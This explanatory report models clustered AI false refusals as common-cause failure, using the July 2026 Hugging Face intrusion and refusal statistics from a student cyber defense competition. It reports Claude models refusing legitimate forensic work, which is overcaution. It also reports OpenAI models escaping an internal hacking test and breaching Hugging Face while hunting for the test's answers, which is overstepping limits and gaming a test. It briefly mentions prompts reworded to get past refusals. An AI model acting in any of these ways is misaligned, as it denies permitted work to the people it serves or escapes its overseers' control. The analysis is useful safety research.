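# AI refusals that cluster in emergencies, analyzed as common-cause failure

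## False refusals and the engineering of failures with a shared cause

Companies that run AI models train them to refuse certain requests, mainly those that could help someone build a weapon, break into a computer or hurt a person. A false refusal occurs when a model mistakenly declines a legitimate request. For example, a toxicologist may ask about a lethal dose to treat a poisoning, or a security analyst may paste in malicious code to learn what it did to a server. These requests look much like ones a poisoner or an attacker would write, so models sometimes refuse them.

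On an ordinary day, a false refusal is a nuisance, and the user can reword the question, try another model or do the work by hand. In an emergency, false refusals can be more common and more harmful. People responding to a cyberattack or a wave of violent threats have to show the model the attacker's code or the threats themselves, which is the kind of material providers train models to refuse. Refusals of this kind locked out responders to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Switching models helps little if every available model has the same weakness.

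Engineers who design power grids and nuclear reactors have studied since the 1960s how backups can fail along with the systems they back up. They call this common-cause failure, and most of their models of it need only a few lines of arithmetic. The same arithmetic applies, within limits, to AI refusals.

### Refusal layers and their two errors

A refusal layer is any part of an AI service that can block a request. The most obvious layer is the model itself, which learns during training to decline certain kinds of request and does so in its ordinary reply. Many providers add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores the user's text or the main model's answer and stops the exchange if the score passes a threshold. The provider can also restrict or suspend the user's account. Unlike a model refusal or a classifier block, an account action outlasts the request that triggered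 it, so it can block harmless requests for days.

AI agents, which run commands and use other software on a user's behalf, often have further checks on each action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common design in which fixed rules search the text of a proposed action for dangerous patterns, and then one or more language models judge the action. Some deployments add a human reviewer at the end.

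Any such layer can err by blocking a legitimate request (a false refusal) or by letting through a harmful one (missed misuse). If the layer is a classifier with a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more misuse but blocks more legitimate work, and raising it does the reverse. A provider can reduce both errors at once only with a better classifier or better information about who is asking and why.

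Delays make it harder to count failures. The layers in Yang's tests could return a verdict of "review", which sends the action to a human, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang scored that verdict as a catch or a miss. False refusals that are later reversed are also hard to score. A provider that lifts a mistaken block after two days has corrected its error by its own standards, but for a team whose crisis lasted one day, the delay was effectively a refusal.

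### Series and parallel

The layers inside one service stand in series, because a request gets through only if every layer lets it through. Suppose the layers make their mistakes independently, and write p for the share of legitimate requests that each one blocks. A legitimate request survives them all with a probability equal to the product of the (1 − p) terms, so the service as a whole falsely refuses a share

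1 − ∏(1 − p)

of legitimate requests. Three layers with false refusal rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% give a combined rate of 1.59%, which is almost their plain sum. The effect is easier to notice at higher rates. Three layers that each block about 21% of legitimate requests will between them block half, although none of the three looks disastrous alone.

Overlap between the layers lowers the combined refusal rate. If all three refuse the same requests, the service refuses only as often as its strictest layer, which is 1% in the small example. So within a single service, a legitimate user is better off when the layers wrongly refuse the same requests.

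Separate services are in parallel, so a user who can turn to two of them is stuck only if both refuse. A joint refusal is the refusal of the same legitimate request by every model that the user can turn to. If two services each falsely refuse 2% of requests, independently, a joint refusal occurs 0.04% of the time. If they refuse the same requests, it occurs 2% of the time, and the second service doesn't help. Overlap in refusals therefore hurts the user across services, although it helps within one.

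Yang notes that a harmful agent action gets past a stack of checks only if every layer misses it, whereas a single layer is enough to raise a false alarm.

| | Layers inside one service | Separate services open to one user |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal | One layer is enough to cause it. The rates roughly add. | Every service must refuse. The rates multiply if the services err independently. |
| Missed misuse | Every layer must miss. The rates multiply if the layers err independently. | One service is enough to cause it. The rates roughly add. |

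The right-hand column shows a drawback of trying to solve false refusals by keeping more models available. A second service that helps a legitimate user after a false refusal also gives a malicious user a second try.

Every probability in the table calculated by multiplication assumes that failures are independent, and the result can change greatly if they aren't. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques used together that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all ten to fail and they fail independently, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. Dung and Mai are discussing safeguards against AI catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to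 a user with ten chatbots.

### Common-cause failure and coupling factors

Much of the vocabulary for failures between these two extremes comes from nuclear safety. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use the handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) to assess incidents at American reactors. In this usage, a common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components at or near the same time from one shared cause. The analysts first group equipment that has a high potential to fail from the same cause. They follow the agency's 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, under which the members of a group are usually similar in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

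A coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to the same cause of failure. If water in the diesel fuel stops two generators, the water is the cause and their shared fuel tank is the coupling factor. The industry standard that NRC cites lists four coupling factors for modelers to consider: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance.

All four have counterparts in AI services. Two products are coupled through design if they run on the same underlying model, or on models trained on similar examples of what to refuse. One supplier's policy change can make every product built on its model refuse more overnight, much as one bad maintenance procedure can damage every pump in a plant. Environment and service conditions correspond to the requests. When a responder pastes the same malicious code into two services, the code is a common input, however much the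 services differ.

Buying from two vendors deals with only some of this. NRC notes that a different manufacturer may not mean a different design, and it pools failure data for emergency diesel generators from makers such as Fairbanks Morse, Worthington and General Motors. Even when designs differ significantly, the agency considers it justifiable in most cases to group the machines together, since they probably share an environment and maintenance practices. The analysts usually put a generator in a separate group only when it is different enough to need its own failure data, and they concede that this is optimistic because some coupling remains.

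In 1998, auxiliary feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, some driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, failed because the packing that seals them had gone bad. Using different drivers did not protect the pumps from this shared fault. The NRC nevertheless advises its analysts not to model such cases explicitly, because there is too little data, and to treat the matter as an uncertainty. Similar caution seems right for AI models that differ in some respects but may still fail together.

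One of the NRC's principles for analyzing incidents is useful to anyone who keeps a backup model. After one component of a group has failed, showing that the others still work neither eliminates nor reduces the potential for common-cause failure. A backup model that answers a test question under ordinary conditions may still refuse in an emergency.

### The event that creates the need and removes the help

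An ordinary common-cause failure can happen when nobody needs the equipment, but a common-cause initiator both creates the need for a safeguard and disables that safeguard. *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines it for nuclear plants as an event that requires the reactor to shut down and at the same time disables one or more of the systems needed to control the plant afterwards.

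The standard example is the loss of off-site power. A reactor runs much of its equipment on electricity from the grid. When the grid connection fails, the reactor has to shut down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and the pumps that should carry the heat away lose their normal power supply. Diesel generators are there to supply backup power. A US study that IAEA summarizes counted 55 losses of off-site power in 533 plant-years, or about one per plant per decade. Faults at the plant caused the largest number, and most of those ended within half an hour. Outages caused by severe weather or grid trouble were rarer and lasted longer, so IAEA treats them more like common-cause initiators and the short ones more like routine disturbances.

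An emergency can act on AI services in the same way. A cyberattack gives a security team an urgent reason to ask for help, and it also puts malicious code into the request. The refusal layers then work as designed, on inputs that resemble the ones they should stop, so unlike in a power cut, nothing inside the AI service has broken.

The IAEA also explains that analysts who leave an initiating event off their list underestimate the frequency of core damage. The shortfall is the frequency of that event multiplied by the probability that the safety systems fail *given that the event has happened*. A system's average failure rate over the year is the wrong number to use for that probability. Using the average is also the main mistake in measuring false refusals, as a worked example will show after the simplest standard model is introduced.

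### The beta factor

The beta-factor model divides a component's failures into two parts. With Q for the total probability that the component fails, NRC writes

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

where β, the beta factor, is the fraction of the component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backups. The model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group at once. For two channels that each fail with probability q, it follows that

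P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The term βq is the contribution of the shared cause. The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

If each channel fails 1% of the time (q = 1%), two independent channels would both fail 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of only 0.1, both fail about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often, and nearly all of that comes from the shared-cause term, βq. Making each channel ten times more reliable therefore reduces joint failures only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. Adding a third or fourth channel barely helps, because in this model the shared cause disables every channel.

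A beta factor can also be estimated from data. Two of the language-model judges in Yang's study each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, which gives a beta factor of about 0.46. These figures measure missed misuse rather than false refusals, but they show that β need not be small for AI components.

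NRC's plant models use the more detailed alpha-factor model, which tracks failures separately by how many members of a group they disable. Plant owners have also mostly stopped using the beta factor. NRC still considers it useful when information about common-cause failures is limited or a simpler approach is enough, and there is far less data on joint refusals than on reactor failures, which the industry has reported for decades. The beta factor is therefore a natural first model for AI refusals, though it has one defect that matters a great deal here.

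### A two-state example

Suppose a user has two AI services. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. In normal times, each service falsely refuses 2% of the requests the user needs answered. In an emergency, each falsely refuses 50%. One needed request in a hundred comes during an emergency. Within normal times and within emergencies, the two services make their mistakes independently of each other.

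Each service's average false refusal rate is then

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50% = 2.48%

An analyst who knows only this average, and treats the services as independent, squares it and predicts a joint refusal for 0.06% of needed requests. The true figure is

0.99 × (2%)² + 0.01 × (50%)² = 0.29%

which is nearly five times higher. And this is still an average over both states. Inside the emergency the user meets a joint refusal 25% of the time.

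| | Normal times | Emergency | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of needed requests | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| False refusals by each service | 2% | 50% | 2.48% |
| Joint refusals, true rate | 0.04% | 25% | 0.29% |
| Joint refusals predicted from the average, assuming independence | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Joint refusals predicted with a beta factor of 0.1 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |

A beta factor of 0.1 gives a joint refusal rate of 0.30%, close to the true 0.29%, but it spreads those refusals evenly over all requests. Out of a million needed requests, the 990,000 made in normal times produce 396 joint refusals, and the 10,000 made in emergencies produce 2,500. About 86% of the joint refusals therefore happen in 1% of the traffic. The fitted beta factor overstates the joint refusal rate in normal times by a factor of seven and understates it in emergencies by a factor of more than eighty.

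The gap between 0.06% and 0.29% is the variance of the refusal rate across states. When two services have equal refusal rates in any given state and err independently within it, their joint refusal rate is the square of the average rate, here 0.06%, plus that variance, here 0.23%. If the rate were the same in every state, the variance would be zero and multiplying the averages would be correct. Two services with no technology in common can therefore still produce clustered joint refusals if their refusal rates rise at the same time.

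The clustering is also hard to see in pooled data. Across all requests in this example, the correlation between the two services' false refusals is only about 0.09, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. An evaluator could reasonably call that weak. A test set drawn from normal traffic would not show the clustering at all. It would contain no emergency requests, so each service would falsely refuse 2% of requests, and the two services' refusals would appear independent, as they are in normal times.

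When one service falsely refuses a request, that request is more likely to belong to an emergency, so a fallback service is also more likely to refuse it. Before the user tries the first service, the second has a 2.48% chance of falsely refusing. If the first falsely refuses, the chance that the request belongs to an emergency rises from 1% to about 20%, and the chance that the second will also refuse rises to nearly 12%. After two false refusals, a third service of the same kind would refuse 43% of the time.

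A third service still helps a little, lowering the rate of joint refusal in the emergency from 25% to 12.5%. Under the beta-factor model, it would change almost nothing. The alpha-factor model can represent this partial benefit because it counts double and triple failures separately. But when fitted to the pooled record, it fails as the beta-factor model does, because no single set of factors describes both the emergency and normal times. Among requests that at least one of the three services falsely refuses, all three refuse 2% overall, 14% in the emergency, and about one in seven thousand in normal times.

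A backup whose refusal rate stays constant helps far more. Suppose the second service is replaced by one that falsely refuses 10% of needed requests, both in normal times and in emergencies. On average, the new service falsely refuses four times as often as the one it replaces. Yet the rate at which both services refuse falls from 25% to 5% in the emergency, and from 0.29% to 0.25% overall. A buyer who ranked backup models by their average refusal rate would therefore pick the wrong one here. Dung and Mai similarly argue that safety research should often favor techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques over techniques that merely fail less often.

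The figure of 1% for emergency traffic is also questionable, because it weights all needed requests equally, while some matter more than others to an incident response team. If a tenth of the team's important requests fall in emergencies, the overall joint refusal rate becomes 2.5%, and nearly 99% of the joint refusals happen in the emergency.

### Storms and power lines

In 1964 the engineers Gaver, Montmeat and Patton published two-state methods for calculating the reliability of power systems when the weather alternates between normal and stormy. An overhead line seldom fails on a calm day but fails far more often in a storm, and two lines that serve the same town go through the same storms. An engineer who uses each line's average failure rate over the year and treats the lines as independent will underestimate how often both are down, for the same reason as in the example above.

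Roy Billinton of the University of Saskatchewan and his colleagues developed these weather models over the following decades, and the clustering of outages in bad weather became known as failure bunching. In the basic version the average failure rate of a line is

λ_average = (N × λ_normal + S × λ_storm) / (N + S)

where N and S are the average lengths of normal and stormy spells. The average is easy to measure, which is why utilities have it. The two separate rates require someone to record the weather at the time of each failure. Later versions also distinguish between storms in which crews can repair a line and storms in which they have to wait, and that choice changes how long both lines stay down. A user who appeals against a mistaken block is in much the same position, since the provider may have its own queue that week.

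Power engineers usually distinguish common-cause failure in the strict sense, such as a tower collapsing and taking down both of its circuits, from bunching, such as two lines on different routes failing in the same storm. In the second case the failures are separate, but the storm raised the failure rate of both lines. The broader definition used here, two or more failures from one shared cause, covers both cases because it counts the storm as a cause. The distinction still affects whether a second supplier helps. A faulty policy update at one supplier resembles the falling tower, and a second supplier protects against it. An emergency that fills everyone's requests with suspicious material is more like the storm, and a second supplier protects against it only if its models react differently to that material.

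### Where the analogy stops

A line in a storm fails by chance. A refusal is a decision about content, and this affects nearly every number above.

Repeating a refused request is a poor substitute for having a backup component. The same request may occasionally succeed on a second attempt because a model's replies are partly random, but the text that triggered the refusal is still there. Rewording the request can work better, and a grid operator has no equivalent option when a line falls. But rewording takes time, and it can't remove the suspicious material when the task is to work with that material.

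The assumption that services err independently within each state is also doubtful, because emergency requests vary. Suppose half of them contain raw malicious code and the other half only ask how to restore a backup. If both services refuse every request in the first half and none in the second, each has a false refusal rate of 50%, as in the worked example, but they refuse the same requests, so the joint rate is also 50%. The 25% in the worked example assumes that the services' refusals are independent. Any tendency to flag the same requests as dangerous raises the joint rate above 25%, up to a maximum of 50%.

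A false refusal rate depends on both the model and the mix of requests it receives, whereas a failure rate can be assigned to a type of pump. A provider's rate for everyday conversation is therefore of little use to a hospital or a security team, and a beta factor estimated from one mix may be useless for another.

Providers can also change the rate of false refusals by moving a threshold, which can be done in an afternoon, or by exempting users they have checked. A utility has no such control over the wind. But a higher threshold, which blocks fewer legitimate requests, also lets more misuse through, possibly during the same emergency. An attacker can also falsely tell an AI service that there is an emergency and that he is there to help, whereas a false claim that the grid has failed won't start a diesel generator.

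## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyze the attack, but the models refused much of the work. The team finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, before the company knew which model had driven the agent. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) identified the attacker as a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. On July 27 Hugging Face published a long technical report, which also named the models that had refused.

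### The attack and the log it left

The agent's first recovered action dates from July 9. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates its entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday, July 11. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software, then collected credentials and moved from one internal cluster of machines to another. The security team cut off the agent's access on July 13.

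The emergency continued because stolen credentials keep working until someone revokes them. The responders needed to know quickly which ones the agent had touched and what it had done with them. Most of the evidence was in a log they had recovered from an outside server that the agent used as its base. In the July 27 report, the company's engineers count about 17,600 actions and call it impractical to reconstruct them by hand. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces long passages of that report.

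Most of those actions had failed, and the few that mattered were scattered among them. The agent had also split its messages into chunks, scrambled them with a key and compressed them. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team found after reproducing the key.

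Even the human responders had trouble telling harmless code from harmful code. The agent had left pieces of its test across the company's systems, and they looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organization SANS, reports that Hugging Face therefore rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### What the responders submitted

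The team first tried to analyze the logs with what Hugging Face calls "frontier models behind commercial APIs", leading hosted models that other software can query. The team had to submit large amounts of the agent's actual commands, the code it had used to exploit flaws, and traces of the channel through which it received instructions. The guardrails blocked these requests because, Hugging Face explained, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to noze, the July 27 report adds that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

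Rewording the requests could not have helped much. The team couldn't replace the code with a neutral description, because it wanted the model to describe the code.

Hugging Face has not said which refusal layer stopped the work. Claude itself might have refused, or a separate classifier might have cut off the exchange. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, also mentioned the risk of having an account flagged during an incident, but did not say this had happened to his team. Each of these problems would need a different fix, since a responder can sometimes argue with a model, for example, but not with a classifier.

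### The switch to GLM-5.2

The replacement was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had released a month before. According to noze, the team ran a version that Nvidia had compressed to need less memory. Hugging Face used AI agents built on the model to work through the whole log. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and extracted traces that defenders could use to recognize the same attacker elsewhere. GLM-5.2 also helped the team decode most of the scrambled messages.

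Hugging Face claims two benefits. The first is speed, since the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. But that compares AI with human analysts, so it doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have compared with a Claude model that had agreed to help. Because of the refusals, the team lost time on blocked requests and on getting another model running. Hugging Face has never published how much time, but it can't have been more than a few days, because the company says it detected the intrusion in the same week as its July 16 disclosure and had already run the analysis by then.

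The refusals also seem to have hindered the investigation more than the effort to remove the agent. The last action in the log came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the team had cut the agent's network access, so nobody could have analyzed the complete log during the attack. Some analysis may have started earlier, but the likely harm was a delay in learning which credentials and data were at risk. No public evidence suggests that the refusals let the agent stay longer.

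The other benefit was confidentiality. Hugging Face says that because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in it left its environment. This can be true only of the work done after the switch. The blocked requests had already sent some of the agent's commands to an outside provider, since a provider has to receive a request before its guardrails can refuse it. A team that wants to keep its attack logs secret would need to use a local model from the start.

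### One provider or several

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face blamed "the providers' safety guardrails" without naming the providers. Commentators differed on which models were involved. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, guessed that they came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Soni and Singh, reporting for Reuters on July 22, wrote that leading American models had declined the task. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, described one unnamed model from an American company.

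According to the July 27 report, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Claude Fable, "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). So the only refusals on record come from one provider. The original plural may have been loose wording, or a second company's model may also have refused without being named.

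Hugging Face has corrected its account on at least two other points. It now puts the duration at about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside its own systems. It also clarified that the agent had not breached the infrastructure of the cloud company Modal, only an unsecured service that one of Modal's customers was running there. Neither correction concerns the refusals, and later retellings still use the plural "providers". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, attributes the blocks to "providers" but names only the two Claude models.

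Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Soni and Singh asked the company whether its safeguards were hindering security work and got no immediate response, but they asked five days before Hugging Face named the models. Forlini's article on the naming includes no comment from Anthropic.

The case is good evidence that two models from one provider are poor backups for each other in an emergency, but only weak evidence that models from different providers would refuse together.

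### The attack as a shared cause

The intrusion was a common-cause initiator in the International Atomic Energy Agency's sense, because the attack that made the team need help also supplied the text that triggered the refusals. It also weakened the oldest fallback, doing the work by hand. The responders could have read through two hundred actions in a day or two, but the attack involved 17,600, which was too many to review practically without AI models.

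Several factors coupled the two Claude models. The same company trained both and decides what both should refuse, and the responders gave both the same kind of material. Anthropic had also deliberately linked the two product lines, making Opus the backup for Fable for some users. Soni and Singh note that Fable routes cybersecurity queries to an older model, and Willison quotes a June announcement in which Anthropic identifies that model as Opus 4.8. Hugging Face has not said which version of Opus it tried.

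How strongly the models' refusals overlapped is impossible to calculate from "a large part". Suppose, purely for illustration, that each model refused 60% of the requests:

| How the two models' refusals overlap | Requests that both refuse |
|---|---|
| As little as possible | 20% |
| As independent events would | 36% |
| Completely | 60% |

In the first row, the team could have finished four-fifths of its work by passing each blocked request to the other model. The team gave up on both models, which suggests that their refusals overlapped more than in that row. But it may also have preferred one reliable model to switching between two unreliable ones, and it had confidentiality reasons to work locally. Estimating a beta factor would require a list of the requests with both models' responses, and Hugging Face has not published even the number of refusals.

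The rise in refusals from normal times is also hard to measure. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes Anthropic's June estimate that Fable's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. "A large part" is presumably far more than 5%, but the average covers all of Fable's users, few of whom paste in attack code, and it counts sessions, whereas Hugging Face was describing its work. The right comparison would be the share of Hugging Face's own security requests that Claude refused in an ordinary week. The company has said little about ordinary weeks, only that a language model sorts its security alerts and helped flag this intrusion. It has not said which model, so this doesn't show that Claude handled routine security data without trouble.

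It is unclear whether a second American provider would have helped. Soni and Singh report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also has protections designed to block cyber work, so it could plausibly have refused. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged in June that Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. If so, Fable's behavior is a poor guide to what other models would have done with the same log.

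GLM-5.2 analyzed that log, so the material did not make refusal inevitable. But unlike Claude, GLM-5.2 was trained by another company and ran without a provider's classifiers or account rules. Nobody tested these two differences separately. The common cause may have been one supplier's strict policy, which blocked both of its models, or something that would have blocked any hosted model with strong guardrails.

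### Full refusals for the defenders, reduced ones for the attacker

The agent had worked under looser rules than the models that refused to help investigate it. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the upper limit of that ability, OpenAI reduced the models' refusals on cybersecurity and left off the classifiers it uses on its public products. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

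Hugging Face had complained of an asymmetry before it knew any of this. In its July 16 disclosure, it supposed that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an open-weight model without refusals. Either way, it wrote, no usage policy bound the attacker, while guardrails blocked the company's own forensic work. The complaint was accurate, but both guesses were wrong, because the model's developer had relaxed the refusals in its own laboratory.

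The case is limited as evidence about criminals, because a criminal who subscribes to GPT-5.6 Sol gets the version with its safeguards on. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also urges readers to keep the incident in proportion, since the test measured the most the model could do and not the behavior of a product on sale. In addition, no single provider favored the attacker over the victim, since OpenAI loosened its refusals for a test and Anthropic's refusals blocked the defenders.

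Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that rules that restrict legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models create "an asymmetric disadvantage". He expects the gap to widen as open models improve. His argument requires only that attackers have some capable model without restrictions. Hugging Face had just shown how useful an open model could be, but its use of GLM-5.2 on the log did not test how much the model would help someone carry out an intrusion.

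The case also shows that AI developers have more control over refusals than their customers do. OpenAI could reduce its models' refusals to run a benchmark, but a customer during an incident can at most ask for an exception.

### The argument over the guardrails

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It said it was sharing its experience with the providers, and it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

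Delangue went further than his company's statement. He told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code, and that "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." In a post that Soni and Singh quote, he wrote that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions". He has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face is built around open models, and he has long opposed policies that would restrict them. That is no reason to doubt that the refusals happened, but it makes the missing figures more of a problem, because the public account comes almost entirely from the company that experienced the refusals. Even the post-mortem that Lee and others wrote for security executives went to the response team for review, which helps with accuracy but doesn't make it an independent check.

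David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, cited the incident to argue against the restrictions on American models. He wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle", and that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". SiliconANGLE (2026) dates the post to July 19, two days before OpenAI revealed that the attacker was an American model whose refusals had been reduced. Sacks also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had fixed 15 security bugs that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refused to work on.

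His second statement fairly describes what happened, but his first is stronger than the incident can support. He has a good case for the narrow task of reading an attack log, because if anyone can download a model that does it, a refusal by Claude withholds little from an attacker and a lot from a defender. But a provider can't just permit "log analysis" and forbid hacking, because it has to use the text to tell them apart. Soni and Singh point out that attackers in recent breaches had tricked AI models by passing off their requests as legitimate defensive work. Refusing also still withholds something from an attacker on tasks where the American models are much better than the open ones.

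Others wanted to change who gets access and leave the refusals in place for everyone else. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told Soni and Singh that the answer was "not simply to remove" the guardrails. He wants the labs to replace uniform refusals with controlled access to different levels of capability. A commentary from the think tank CEPA assumes that sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless of the rules, and argues that policymakers should therefore ask whether defenders can get them too. It cites Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as a reason to embrace open models.

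When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether it was concerning that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model, he did not answer directly and said it was very important to put these tools in defenders' hands (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Access after the event

By then, OpenAI had begun to do so for Hugging Face. On July 21, it said it had added the company to its trusted access program, a form of verified access for defenders, which a July 28 update named as Trusted Access for Cyber.

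The announcement came eight days after the team cut off the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face was already containing the damage and reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked on July 20 for help revoking the stolen Hugging Face credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realized only then that its escaped models were behind the breach. The new access might speed up the next investigation, but it came too late for the urgent part of this one. It also applies to OpenAI's models, while the refusals on record came from Anthropic's.

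Anthropic had its own exception process well before July. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude in April about a feature of the programming tool Git and getting a block message. The message linked to a form for the company's Cyber Verification Program, through which users could request an adjustment.

Hugging Face has not said whether it applied to either program before the attack or tried to during the response. If it never applied, preparing in the spring might have prevented the lockout, and the case is little evidence of how well verified access works. If Anthropic had already approved the team and Claude refused anyway, the program failed in the conditions it was meant for. Lee would not rely on such programs at all: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." His rule is sensible for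 a company with Hugging Face's hardware and staff, but a smaller company may have no model of its own to test.

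## Refusals measured in a student cyber defense competition

Hugging Face never published how many requests the Claude models refused. The best available counts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems while professional hackers attack them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 exchanges from the contest, each a student's prompt and a model's reply. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. They treat every refusal as false because the contest authorized the students to defend these systems.

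Three models released in 2024 produced the replies, and 291 replies (12.2%) were refusals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2% of the time, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6% of the time, about a third as often as Claude.

Campbell and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the same prompt, so it is less clear whether having all three would have helped. If the refusals were independent, a student who could try every model would be refused by all of them on 0.13% of prompts. If Llama refused only prompts that the other two also refused, the figure would be 6.6%, about fifty times as high.

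### Attack words and claims of authorization

Refusal rates varied widely with the wording of the prompt and with the task.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and authorization | 50.0% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
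| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary is a list of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused prompts containing one of these words 2.72 times as often as other prompts. But the published rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained one and that the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, almost nine in ten, were for prompts with none of the words.

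Campbell and colleagues call the two groups of prompts semantically equivalent but did not match prompts in pairs. A student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who doesn't, so differences in the tasks may account for part of the gap.

More surprisingly, models were more likely to refuse students who claimed authorization, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), than students who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate the claim with attackers, who often make it. Their authorization label is loose, however, because it also covers prompts that merely mention "our network" or "competition".

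Campbell and colleagues tested this result by having a language model rewrite prompts to remove the statement of authorization while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Only a little over a hundred prompts contained such a statement, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. The method may also have exaggerated the effect, because they describe rewriting prompts that the models had already refused. Some of those prompts would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change, and the researchers don't report retrying them with the original wording.

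In the published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on the network, to train "our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but helped when the rewritten prompt mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and enhancing skills. Such a tool attacks passwords, so the first refusal is false only to someone who knows about the contest, which Llama had no way to verify.

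The 50.0% refusal rate for prompts with both features is even weaker evidence. It works out to five refusals in ten prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. Responders can't count on a claim of authorization to get them past a refusal, and the claim may make a refusal more likely. Checking responders' identities in advance avoids relying on the claim.

### What predicts a refusal

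Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. The most useful input was the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier using only embeddings scored 0.827, while one using the labels for attack vocabulary and authorization scored 0.572.

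Refusals also clustered among similar prompts. The models had refused an average of 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

The researchers conclude that models refuse prompts whose meaning lies close to harmful content, and that simple keyword matching doesn't explain the refusals. This is plausible and fits the 255 refusals of prompts without attack words. But the gap between the two scores exists partly because attack words are rare. A label that applies to 5% of prompts can't rank the other 95%. At the rates above, attack vocabulary alone would score only about 0.54, even though it nearly triples the refusal rate. Embeddings also reflect the words in a prompt, so their high score doesn't rule out a direct effect of particular words.

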